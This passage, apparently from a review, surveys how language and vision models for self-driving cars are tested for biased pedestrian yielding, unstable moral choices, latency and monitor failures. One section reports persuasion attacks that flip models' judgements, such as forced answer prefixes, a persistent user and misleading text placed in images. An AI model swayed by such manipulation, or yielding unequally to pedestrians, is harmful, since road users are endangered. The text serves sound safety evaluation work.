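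Each scene then needs many wordings. Manalu and colleagues used a comparison with a harmless paraphrase for trajectories, and it also works for a choice between two manoeuvres. For each wording, the tester records how often the model crosses with and without the lorry, and takes the difference. The tester then averages these differences and subtracts the average difference that the blue car makes. The result estimates how much the model responds to the lorry as a reason.

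How much to trust that average depends on the number of wordings more than on the number of runs. Suppose a tester writes ten wordings and runs each 30 times with the lorry and 30 times without. Crossing falls by 15 percentage points on average, but the fall varies from wording to wording with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error is then

30 / √10 ≈ 9.5 points

so a fall of 15 could easily be chance. Someone who treated all the runs as independent would get a standard error of about 4 points and announce a clear effect. The published uncertainty ranges for the *CARE-Drive* equation invite the same mistake, because its 3,600 decisions came from only 120 combinations of facts and instructions. Thirty wordings with ten runs each would cost our tester no more than ten with thirty, and would bring the standard error down to roughly 6 points.

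As with the facts, the tester should vary the instructions about the answer (explanation length, language and the order of the two options) and report the results for each setting separately. An average over short and long explanations would have hidden the most important finding about GPT-4.1. If a developer fixes one setting for the vehicle, only the results for that setting count, and any later change to it requires a new test.

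If a model will work from cameras, the lorry has to appear in the images, not in the text. Editing images creates a problem similar to the wording problem, because the model may react to traces of the edit. Manalu and colleagues compared three methods of removing objects, had five people rate the results, and chose the one that also erased shadows and reflections. They still discarded some scenes, such as those where a vehicle was gone but the red glare of its tail lights remained. A tester can measure the remaining effect of editing by removing an irrelevant object of similar size, such as a parked van on the far pavement, and checking whether the decision stays the same.

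## Testing for unequal treatment and unstable moral choices

When a pedestrian is waiting to cross a road without traffic lights, an approaching car has to stop or drive on. Usually nobody gets hurt either way, but a fleet makes this decision thousands of times a day. If it stops less often for some people than for others, those people wait longer and may take more risks to cross. Human drivers treat pedestrians differently. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins reported in 2015 that Black pedestrians in the United States waited about 32% longer than white pedestrians for a driver to yield.

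Language models learn from what people write and photograph, so they could have picked up the same habit. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark called FairYield, which has one method for text and another for images.

### Changing only the description of the person

For the text method, the researchers took 23,812 images from three public driving datasets, each with one labelled pedestrian. They picked 3,346 in which the pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame. A vision-language model, Qwen-3-VL, described each scene in at most five sentences. The researchers deleted words that revealed the pedestrian's gender and removed descriptions that already implied the car had to stop, which left 3,157. They then added the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity,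 religion, disability, age, skin tone or wealth to copies of each description and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral stopped in nearly every version. Qwen-3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text gave no gender, but for only 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralysed.

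The 10% may partly reflect a near-contradiction in the text, which describes someone stepping into the road as paralysed. A model might predict that the person will stay put. All four models stopped less often for people described as paralysed than for people with other labels. But the near-contradiction doesn't explain why Qwen-3 also stopped less often for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD.

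The gap between "female" and no stated gender also needs a control for irrelevant detail, like the blue car in the cyclist scene. The control could be a sentence such as "The pedestrian is wearing a grey jacket". Qwen-3 also stopped significantly less often for women than for men, which a general reaction to extra text would not explain.

Since each scene appears in every version, a tester can compare the versions scene by scene. Suppose that adding "The pedestrian is deaf" turns *b* = 60 decisions to stop into decisions to drive on, and *c* = 20 the other way. If the sentence had no systematic effect, the 80 changes would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

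(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 40² / 80 = 20

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so 20 is strong evidence of unequal treatment. The threshold has to be stricter when there are many comparisons. FairYield has 14 versions of each scene for disability alone, which makes 91 pairs. At a 5% threshold, four or five of those pairs could look unequal by chance.

Small gaps can still matter. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men. If a fleet made 100,000 such decisions a day, split evenly between women and men, it would fail to stop for 500 more men than women each day. The high stopping rates of the three steadier models may also hide larger differences, because FairYield counts only the more likely answer. A model whose probability of answering "yes" drops from 95% to 55% when the pedestrian is disabled still counts as stopping. Comparing the probabilities would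 reveal the drop.

### Comparing people the model itself tells apart

Photographs don't allow such substitutions, because no dataset shows the same scene with a different person in it. FairYield therefore relies on the model's answers. The model first judges whether the pedestrian intends to cross, and whether stopping is necessary and sufficient for a safe crossing. If it answers yes to all three, the researchers ask in separate prompts whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's gender, skin tone and other features most likely are. A consistent model would always answer that the car should stop, whoever the pedestrian was.

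The medians in the table are the middle values across all the groups of pedestrians.

| Model | Median stopping rate | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | 35% for people it classed as female, 28% for male |
| SPHINX | 15% | 20% for people it classed as Black, 10% for white |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | 7% for people it classed as fair-skinned, 0% for dark-skinned |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | 50% for people it classed as Indian, under 4% for most other ethnicities |

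The low medians are more alarming than the differences. LLaVA-NeXT judged that stopping was necessary and then advised against it about 99% of the time. Qwen-2.5-VL advised against stopping for 93% of the people it classed as fair-skinned, the skin tone it treated best. Closing the gaps between groups would not make any of these models fit to decide when to stop. (Some of them may simply lean towards "no" when asked whether to stop. A tester could check by also asking whether the car should keep driving.)

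Yoldas and colleagues stress that Qwen-2.5-VL's result resembles the pattern among US drivers. SPHINX's result is in the opposite direction, so the evidence that image models inherit this human bias comes from only one of the four models. The cause of Qwen-2.5-VL's gap is also uncertain, because the model may class more people as dark-skinned in night-time or backlit images, and part of the gap would then come from the lighting. LLaVA-NeXT's 50% could rest on very few images.

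Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the image method is weaker than the text method, because the scenes differ in more than the person shown. All the models in the image test had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and each judged single still images without controlling a car. GPT-4o is missing from the image test because it refused to guess people's ethnicity or gender. That refusal protects privacy, but it prevents this kind of audit unless testers get the labels from people.

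Unequal treatment can also begin before any decision, if a model understands scenes less well when certain people are in them. *AutoTrust* (2024) compares models' accuracy on driving scenes with different pedestrians. GPT-4o mini's accuracy differed by 12 percentage points between genders, while that of Dolphins, a model built for driving, differed by only 1. But for the gender on which it did worse, Dolphins was right 49% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini. Since a model can have a small gap and still do poorly for every group, testers should report accuracy for the worst-served group alongside the gap.

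### Crash dilemmas and the order of the options

Researchers have also asked language models whom a car should hit when it can no longer stop. The Moral Machine website had put such cases to the public. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), published in *PLOS One* in 2025, tested 52 language models on them. Most of the models answered between 10,000 and 50,000 scenarios each.

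The researchers computed an average effect between −1 and 1 for each of nine factors, such as age or obeying the law. In choices between pedestrians and passengers, an effect of 0.7 means the model spared the pedestrians in 85% of cases and the passengers in 15%, a difference of 70 percentage points. Most GPT-4o models favoured pedestrians by more than 0.5, compared with 0.1 among people. They also favoured the law-abiding twice as strongly as people did (0.8 against 0.4), but the young less strongly (0.2 against 0.5). Updates could apparently reverse a preference. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers (−0.7), and the next version favoured pedestrians (0.7).

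Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are out of date, but newer studies still use the method, and it has a serious flaw. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) examined the scenarios from Takemoto's original 2024 experiment, whose design the 52-model study follows. The model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", and in every scenario that set passengers against pedestrians, the same label stood for the passengers. A model that always gave the same label, whatever the scenario, would therefore appear to have an absolute preference for one group. Gemini's reversal may reflect a change in how it treats pedestrians or only a change in which label it tends to choose, and these results can't distinguish the two.

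Oh and Demberg generated balanced scenarios and then varied the prompt without changing its meaning, for instance by swapping the labels, reversing the order or replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". These are the average shares of answers that changed, and the share of scenarios in which the model gave the same answer to all 16 versions:

| Model | Changed, "Case" labels | Changed, letter labels | Same answer in all versions |
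|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral, 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

A model that guessed at random would change about half its answers. The largest model changed far fewer, and was most consistent when choosing between more and fewer lives or between humans and pets. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold. Their conclusion is fair for the small models and for finer preferences, such as those based on fitness, but too sweeping for the preference for saving more people.

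Two other driving studies have the same weakness. *Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025) combined group sizes, ages, genders, risks of death and jaywalking into 13,122 scenarios. GPT-4o mini and Mistral-Large saved the pedestrians every time, even when six passengers each had a 60% risk of death (3.6 expected deaths) and two pedestrians each had a 40% risk (0.8). This is not clear evidence that the models favour pedestrians, because "Case 1" always meant hitting the barrier and sacrificing the passengers, and a model that always answered "Case 1" would have produced the same result. The researchers had also refined their prompt until the answers were stable, which may have favoured uniform answers.

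GPT-4 did vary its answers. The odds that it would save the passengers rose about ninefold if all of them were aged 5 to 29 instead of none, and about threefold if all were women. A fixed label can't produce effects like these. (The paper's description also implies that GPT-4 was more willing to hit pedestrians who were crossing legally. This is so odd that the coding is probably reversed.)

SCD-Bench, a safety benchmark for driving models, includes 99 street images with an invented emergency such as brake failure. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gave each model three options, A, B and C, which stood for egoism (protecting the car's occupants), altruism and utilitarianism. Phi-3.5-Vision chose egoism in 100% of cases, DeepSeek-VL chose altruism in 99%, and GLM-4V-9B chose utilitarianism in 100%.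 If the order of the options never changed, as the description suggests, each of these models may have favoured one letter regardless of the moral position it stood for.

The benchmark rewards such uniformity. Its "Stable Value" reduces to *σ* / *σ*_max, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the three percentages and *σ*_max is the largest it could be. Phi-3.5-Vision therefore gets 1.00, and GPT-4o, which chose utilitarianism in 91% of cases and altruism in 9%, gets 0.87. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers need a model's preferences to be predictable, whatever those preferences are. Predictability is useful, but it doesn't make a car that sacrifices everyone outside it any safer, and the right choice should vary with the facts.

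### Newer models, pictures and persuasion

Larger models do answer more like people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, and measured how far each was from the public's average preferences:

*D* = √(Σ (*m*ₖ − *h*ₖ)²)

where *m*ₖ and *h*ₖ are the model's and the public's effects for factor *k*. The distance shrank in proportion to *S*^−0.10, where *S* is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many parameters. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer. Takemoto used the 2024 scenario method, so part of the trend may come from larger models paying more attention to the story and less to the label.

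Closeness to the public is also a doubtful goal. In the Moral Machine data, people favoured the young by 0.5, those of high status by 0.3, the fit by 0.2 and women by 0.1. A model that ignored all four traits, in the spirit of the German ban on choosing victims by personal features, and matched the public on everything else would have a distance of √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.62, and could reduce it only by discriminating on those traits.

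*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five frontier models agreed on the simplest trolley case: all judged it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. But such agreement can depend on how the question is worded. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found that GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to divert the trolley only because the question "Should I...?" triggered a safety refusal. When Himmelreich asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four OpenAI models he tested gave the utilitarian answer.

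Models also seem to have become steadier against trivial rewording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested four larger models, including GPT-4.1, on everyday conflicts from an internet forum. Surface changes flipped 7.5% of judgements, which is within the 4% to 13% that changed when the models were simply asked again. Telling the same story from another person's point of view flipped 24.3%. Testers of driving models should therefore describe a near miss from the pedestrian's point of view as well as the driver's. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models gave the same answer with and without a statement of the consequences in 73% to 97% of dilemmas. Some of the changed answers may be justified, because consequences are often a good reason to decide differently.

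Most of these tests use only text, but a car works from images. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented the same dilemmas as text and as game-style pictures with the story written inside them. With text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one life but lead to ten deaths, and 60% of the time when it would save ten lives but lead to one death. With pictures, it acted 30% to 35% of the time regardless of how many people would be saved or die.

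Preferences such as saving a child over an adult also faded almost to zero with pictures. Yang and colleagues count this as damage to moral reasoning, although some would welcome it in a car. Losing track of how many people will die is harder to defend. In a trolley test, personal attributes made up 95% of what drove Qwen3-VL-8B's choices with pictures, compared with 58% with a written caption. This can be consistent with the fading because the figures are shares of a total. Once a model stops responding to the number of deaths, even weak preferences about people can account for most of what remains. Since the models had to read the dilemma off the picture, the experiment is also weak evidence of how they would respond to people in a real street.

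Deliberate pressure moves the answers furthest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, asked 23 vision-language models whether the behaviour in a picture was acceptable and then tried to change their minds without changing the moral facts. On average, 40.3% of the judgements flipped. The effect depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Judgements that flipped, average |
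|---|---|
| Forcing the answer to begin with the wrong verdict | 63% |
| A user who keeps disagreeing, for up to five turns | 59% |
| An invented justification in the prompt | 43% |
| The same justification written in the image | 25% |
| A tick or cross placed on the image | 13% |

Two of the methods have counterparts on the road, although the scenes tested were not about driving. A late passenger can keep insisting that the car should go, and a car's cameras pick up text on billboards, vans and placards. A tester should therefore include a persistent passenger and misleading text in the scene, particularly if the driving model accepts spoken instructions. Another method, forcing the first words of the model's answer, is not something anyone on the road can do. Larger and newer models were not reliably more stable, though the largest had only 38 billion parameters.

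### Do dilemmas predict ordinary driving?

Many engineers regard crash dilemmas as a distraction. A driver may never have to choose between two groups of victims, and Yoldas and colleagues point out that decisions about yielding are far more common. The dilemmas also assume that the car knows who people are and who will die, but D'Amato and colleagues objected that no car can reliably know this. A model's answer when it is told these things for certain may not resemble what it would do with blurred shapes and a tenth of a second to act.

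Researchers who use dilemmas can reply that, even if such crashes are rare, forcing a model to choose reveals preferences that might also affect everyday driving. A model that values young lives more than old ones in a dilemma might also leave elderly cyclists slightly less room every day, and nobody would notice the pattern from any single pass.

The reply is plausible, but little of the available evidence supports it. GPT-4o models had strong preferences in the Moral Machine test, yet GPT-4o stopped for nearly everyone in FairYield, with differences of about half a percentage point. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to prefer saving fewer people in the dilemmas, with an effect of −0.3, but also stopped for almost every pedestrian. These comparisons are rough because the studies examined different personal features, and a preference is hard to detect when a model stops nearly 100% of the time. A better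 experiment would run the same models on both tests and use harder yielding scenes, such as a pedestrian who hesitates at some distance, so that the cars stop about half the time. Until someone does this, a disturbing answer to a dilemma is a reason to test for the same preference in ordinary driving, which should be tested even if the answers are reassuring.

### Equal treatment and extra care

Yoldas and colleagues suggest two remedies for unequal yielding but have tested neither. One is to filter out personal features before the model decides, which suits systems where one model describes the scene in words and another chooses the manoeuvre. Such filtering is needed because Qwen-3-VL mentioned pedestrians' gender 258 times in the 3,346 descriptions without being asked. The other remedy is steering, which adjusts a model's internal state while it runs so that such features have less influence.

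FairYield's results suggest that filtering would help some models more than others. Qwen-3 stopped most often when the text left out the pedestrian's gender, but Mistral stopped less often when gender was omitted. Filtering is also harder with camera images because there is no word to delete. Blurring faces would hide some cues, but height, clothing and gait would remain, and the blurring might make pedestrians harder to detect.

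A more basic problem is that some personal features, such as being a child, are reasons for extra care. A blind pedestrian can't see whether the car is slowing down. On a road 7 metres wide, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses in 5 seconds, but someone moving at half that speed needs 10. A car that waits 6 seconds for everybody treats them identically but sets off while the slower person is still in the road.

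The car can take some of this care without classifying anyone, by waiting until the person has left its path. But when a child is standing at the kerb, the car has to predict what will happen next, and a filter that removed the child's age would make the prediction worse.

A workable compromise is to let certain features add care but never take it away. Everyone who is about to cross gets at least the same minimum, and the car may slow down earlier or wait longer for a child or a person with a white cane. The minimum has to be safe by itself, because the cameras will sometimes miss the cane. The extra caution costs passengers some time, and developers have to justify each feature that triggers it by a link to the danger of crossing, which ethnicity, religion and wealth don't have. The tester can then write down what should happen when only the person changes:

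| Change to the pedestrian | Whether the car stops | Approach speed and waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, religion or apparent wealth | No change | No change |
| Woman instead of man | No change | No change |
| Child instead of adult | No less often | Slower approach allowed |
| White cane or wheelchair added | No less often | Slower approach and longer wait allowed |

Adding this rule to the prompt may not be enough. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested three prompting remedies against persuasion. Reminding the model of its safety policy restored 22% of the flipped judgements, asking it to review its answer restored 38%, and having it restate the input without the misleading parts restored 31%. Unequal yielding is a different fault and may respond better, but the developer would have to show that by repeating the whole test with the remedy in place. The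 first result to check is the stopping rate for the group that had fared worst, because a remedy can also close the gap by making the car stop less often for everyone else.

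## Limiting the model's authority and planning for failure

A developer can retrain a model after tests show where it goes wrong, but the new version will make mistakes too. The harm these mistakes do depends on what the model can make the car do. A designer can let the model drive, let it choose among manoeuvres that other software has checked, let it only make the car more cautious, or let it only call for help.

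### Four levels of authority

Two situations show the differences. In one, the car is behind the slow cyclist on the road with the double line. In the other, a pedestrian has stepped out too close for the car to stop, and the oncoming lane is empty.

| The model may | Behind the cyclist | When the pedestrian steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Can follow or cross, for good or bad reasons | Can cross, if it decides in time |
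| Choose among checked manoeuvres | Can cross if the checker permits it | Can cross if the checker includes the exception |
| Add caution | Can hold the car back but not make it pass | Can only brake |
| Call for help | Can ask a person whether to pass | Gets no answer in time |

A model that drives can use everything it has learned, so it may save the pedestrian even if no engineer foresaw the situation. But its mistakes also directly affect how the car drives. Few people would want a driver like GPT-4.1, whose decision about the cyclist depended more on the permitted length of its answer than on the gap to an oncoming car.

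At the second level, conventional software generates several manoeuvres, a checker removes the unacceptable ones, and the model picks from the rest. The model then can't steer into a lorry that the checker has detected. The motion model that Wagner and colleagues propose, which executes actions a language model states in words, would fit here if a checker came first. The danger is that an overly strict checker, like the rule-retrieval system of Cai and colleagues, could discard the line crossing that would save the pedestrian before the language model chooses. Yu and colleagues note in their survey that rule-based planners become brittle as the rules and exceptions multiply.

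Separating physical limits from traffic rules helps. The checker can always reject a path through a space that someone else occupies, but keep a path that crosses a lane line on the list under the conditions that D'Amato and colleagues took from the law. Ordinary software can check most of these conditions from measured positions and speeds, so the system doesn't have to rely on the language model to determine whether the oncoming lane is empty. However, someone has to write each exception in advance, so unforeseen cases are still a problem.

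The third level relies on the fact that a mistaken warning usually just causes a delay, while a mistaken permission can kill someone. *Vision and Language* (2026), which reports three case studies, provides some evidence that language models suit this role. It concludes that language made a planner more conservative in unclear scenes but not smarter in general. A model at this level could have kept Waymo's cars from moving off beside the stopped school buses. But it could not have made them let an ambulance through, and it can't make a car cross the line to give the cyclist more room. Extra caution is also harmful if it leaves the car waiting on tram tracks.

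A model that can only call for help can do the least damage. Its usefulness depends on whether it detects a problem and whether someone responds.

The same model can have different levels of authority for different decisions, each based on the relevant test results. If it reliably recognizes a vehicle on fire but responds erratically to oncoming traffic, it could prompt the car to turn round at a fire but have no authority over whether the car crosses a solid line.

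### Rules about distance

A checker needs a definition of "safe". The best-known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed in 2017. Its basic rule gives the gap a car needs in order to stop behind another road user who brakes suddenly:

*d* = *vρ* + ½ *aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*c*

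Here *v* is the car's speed and *u* the speed of the road user in front. The car has a response time *ρ*, during which it might accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the road user in front brakes at most at *c*.

Suppose the car approaches the cyclist at 10 metres per second and she rides at 5. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *c* = 5 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of 5 + 0.25 + 15.1 − 2.5 = 17.9 metres. If the gap falls below that, the car has to brake until the gap is long enough again. Further rules cover sideways distance, right of way and areas the car can't see into.

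This approach is appealing because anyone can check the arithmetic. If the assumptions hold, the car will not run into the cyclist, whatever a neural network recommends. But this depends on correct measurements and on the values of *b* and *c*, which the developer chooses. A developer who assumes that others brake more gently gets a shorter gap and smoother traffic, but puts the cyclist at greater risk.

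The rules also don't account for what objects mean. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, give the example of a charged fire hose lying across a lane at a fire. A car that mistakes the hose for flat debris and drives over it may cut off the firefighters' water, even if it keeps its distance from everyone. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out more generally that methods based on distance and speed are not designed to catch a model that mistakes its direction or describes things that aren't there. The paper tests a monitor for one such error, a conflict over direction as the car approaches a junction. The monitor uses a Simplex switch, an older idea in which a simple, verified controller runs alongside a more complex one and takes over when a check fails.

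The formula also doesn't account for the double line, the queue behind the car or how nervous the cyclist feels, so a car can follow her at exactly the minimum distance for ten minutes and comply the whole time.

### What a delay costs

The response time in the formula has to include any computing that must finish before the car reacts. At 50 kilometres an hour a car travels 13.9 metres per second, so the distance it covers while computing is 13.9 times the delay. These delays are close to ones measured in earlier tests:

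| Delay | Distance travelled | Where a delay like this occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 3 m | nuVLA, planning directly |
| 1.7 s | 24 m | nuVLA, writing its reasons first |
| 4.5 s | 62 m | GPT-4.1, giving short answers about the cyclist |

Suppose a child steps out 30 metres ahead and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which stops it in 14 metres from this speed. With a delay of 0.2 seconds before braking, the car stops after 17 metres in total. With a delay of 1.7 seconds, it has only 6 metres left for braking and hits the child at about 37 kilometres an hour. With a delay of 4.5 seconds, it passes the spot where the child stepped out at full speed and starts braking 32 metres beyond it.

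The delay also affects ordinary following. If the response time behind the cyclist rises from 0.5 to 1.7 seconds, RSS requires a gap of 39.8 metres instead of 17.9.

Designers therefore keep slow reasoning out of emergency braking. AutoMoT, by Huang and colleagues, keeps driving while it reasons, which removes the pause, but its conclusion may describe a scene the car has already left. A car that receives the advice "the oncoming lane is clear" 1.7 seconds late has to check the lane again before acting.

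### Recognizing an unseen situation on the road

The delay matters less if the car can quickly detect that something is unusual and slow down while a larger model works out what to do. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, and a lot of later work starts from it.

Before deployment, an object detector lists what is visible in recordings of normal operation, and a small language model converts each list into an embedding. On the road, the system does the same with the current scene and looks for the closest match. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is

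*s* = −max over *i* of cos(*e*, *e*ᵢ)

where *e* is the embedding of the current scene and the *e*ᵢ are the stored ones. The less the scene resembles anything stored, the higher the score. The alarm threshold is the score that 95% of normal scenes stay below. A lorry carrying traffic lights can trigger the alarm even though lorries and traffic lights are both familiar, because the combination is new.

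The alarm starts a larger language model, which determines whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, selects a fallback. Until the model responds, the controller must keep every fallback it can select feasible. In practice the vehicle usually slows down, because at full speed some fallbacks would soon become impossible.

On a small onboard computer, object detection and embedding together took about 0.05 seconds. GPT-4, reasoning step by step over a network, took 18.9 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel 260 metres. In 500 simulated drone flights, the drone reached the fallback chosen by the language model every time when its planner allowed for the delay, compared with 23% of the time when the planner ignored it.

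The evidence for cars is thinner. Sinha and colleagues tested only anomaly detection, in a simulator. One version caught 95% of the anomalies with 5% false alarms, but it received correct lists of the objects in view. Another worked directly from images and caught 86%, also with 5% false alarms. When its stored images came only from routes without anomalies, the test routes were partly new to it, and its false alarms rose to 57% because it was reacting to unfamiliar streets. A fleet that moves to a new city would have the same trouble with this kind of detector.

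How unusual a scene looks is also a poor guide to its moral weight. A scene with a slow pedestrian still on the crossing when the light changes resembles thousands of recorded ones, so the fast detector does not flag it and the slow model never processes it. The scene with the cyclist is just as ordinary. A designer who wants careful reasoning in such cases needs a second trigger, such as a planned manoeuvre that would break a traffic rule or a person in the car's path as it is about to move off.

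*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes one of several later systems that extend this idea. It does the slow reasoning before an alarm occurs. During normal operation, a vision-language model identifies places to retreat to, such as an empty hard shoulder, and another model lists general dangers, such as "near human". When the alarm comes, the planner plots a route to one of these places, avoiding anything whose description is unusually similar to a listed danger. The system recognizes a person on a ladder as a hazard, even though a person and a ladder may each be harmless alone. It classified written descriptions of road scenes as safe or unsafe about as well as slower reasoning models did. The physical tests used a drone and a four-legged robot, so they don't show how well the method would work in traffic.

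Other researchers have a vision-language model watch continuously. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose an observer that can only hand control to a fallback system. They compressed the model and sped up its computations, cutting the time per check from about 25 seconds to half a second. On video clips made for the British driving theory test, the observer caught 51 of 66 hazards but also raised an alarm in 84 of 180 normal stretches.

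Runwal and colleagues set targets of catching at least 90% of hazards and having at least 80% of alarms be correct. They count the second target as met, but the 82.8% they cite comes from testing a heavily compressed model on still photographs of road damage. With the same kind of compression, the model caught only 11% of hazards in video. For the version that did best on video, 38% of alarms were correct. They sensibly conclude that the observer must not be the only safety layer.

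A monitor can also evaluate the planned path instead of the scene. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and classifies the path as safe or unsafe. On its own, the open model Qwen3-VL flagged only 4.6% of the simulated plans that led to a collision.

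The researchers improved this with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set the alarm threshold. For example, if a developer has 99 recorded plans that ended in a collision and will accept missing one in ten, the developer ranks the plans from most to least dangerous by the model's ratings. The threshold is the rating of the plan in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, and any new plan rated at least that dangerous sets off the alarm. The full method also gives more weight to recordings that resemble the current scene. It raised the share of collision-bound plans that Qwen flagged to 89.6%, but Qwen also flagged 51.8% of the safe ones.

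That many false alarms would make the monitor unusable as an emergency brake. If one plan in 1,000 leads to a collision, among 100,000 plans the monitor catches about 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and flags nearly 52,000 harmless ones. Its alarms might still be useful as a reason to slow down slightly. The guarantee that it misses no more than one in ten dangerous plans also assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the recorded ones, which may not be true of unseen situations. In the test, the scenarios were new but belonged to the same three families as the recordings.

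Adejumo and colleagues use a model to judge what the car has done. The model first works out what the scene requires from a few seconds of video, without being shown the outcome, and then compares this with how the car moved. In 235 generated clips, the method caught 77% of the wrong actions and raised false alarms in 12% of the other clips. They give more detail for a variant of the method, which caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, the errors most likely to hurt somebody. The median check took 46.9 seconds, so the method is better suited to reviewing drives afterwards than to preventing wrong actions.

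A monitor built on the same kind of model as the driving model can also share its blind spots. For example, text in the street scene can mislead both, and so can bad images. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), an alarm for driving models caught 79% of unsafe events under mild image noise, with 4% false alarms. Under severe noise it caught 63%, with 27% false alarms. In the worst images, the planned path broke down while the model's explanations stayed fluent, so a sensible explanation is no evidence that the cameras are working. Simple checks of image quality and an independent sensor such as lidar are less likely to fail in the same way.

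### When stopping makes things worse

An alarm's value depends on the action that follows it. The usual action is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car pulls over or stops in its lane. Despite its name, this is not always the safest choice.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had struck her, and was wrong about its own position. As a result, it kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

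Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here it was dangerous, and recognizing that didn't require weighing competing interests. The software had not detected where the woman was, and it moved the car as if the way were clear. Exponent's explanation doesn't involve a language model, but one that chooses a fallback from camera images could make the same mistake, because the cameras may not show what is under the car.

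A Waymo car behaved differently after it hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. It stopped in its lane almost at once and stayed there. A remote assistant called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. This was an easier case because the child had minor injuries and had walked to the kerb by herself. The order of events is still a good model for a fallback after a collision with a person, in which the car stays still until someone has established where that person is.

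Stopping needs its own reference behaviour, like any other manoeuvre. A stop in the lane may be correct after a collision, dangerous beyond a blind bend on a fast road, and indefensible across the exit of a fire station. If the only fallback is "stop", the monitor's false alarms matter much more, because each one can leave the car stopped in the wrong place. A tester can trigger the fallback in various scenes, including one with a person close to the wheels, and judge the result by the same method as ordinary driving.

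### What remote staff may decide

When a driverless car can't resolve a situation, it can get help from remote staff. In 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. His office is openly critical of the industry, but its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, quotes the companies' answers. In most cases, the staff respond to the car's requests, suggest a route or approve a manoeuvre, and the car does the steering and braking. Tesla is an exception, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

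At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, remote staff can approve choices that take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, possibly including crossing a double line to pass a cyclist. The person approving such a choice needs to know the local law and see far enough up the road. The company also needs to decide beforehand when approval is appropriate, so that the moral question isn't left to whoever is on shift.

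The companies reported average one-way transmission delays of about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Waymo's was 0.15 seconds for staff in the United States and 0.25 for staff abroad, who make up half its remote workforce. That difference would be a serious risk in remote driving, but it matters less when a stationary car requests help, because a person needs much longer than a quarter of a second to read the scene. Markey's office treats it as a serious risk regardless. The frequency of these requests would be more informative, but all seven companies declined to disclose it.

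The companies all said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus after a remote assistant answered "No", which is evidence against this claim. The report raises the possibility that the assistant had no US driving licence or saw outdated images. However, the NTSB places the assistant in Michigan, so staffing abroad doesn't explain the error. It also notes that another car passed the bus just before the assistant answered, which may have made moving on look normal.

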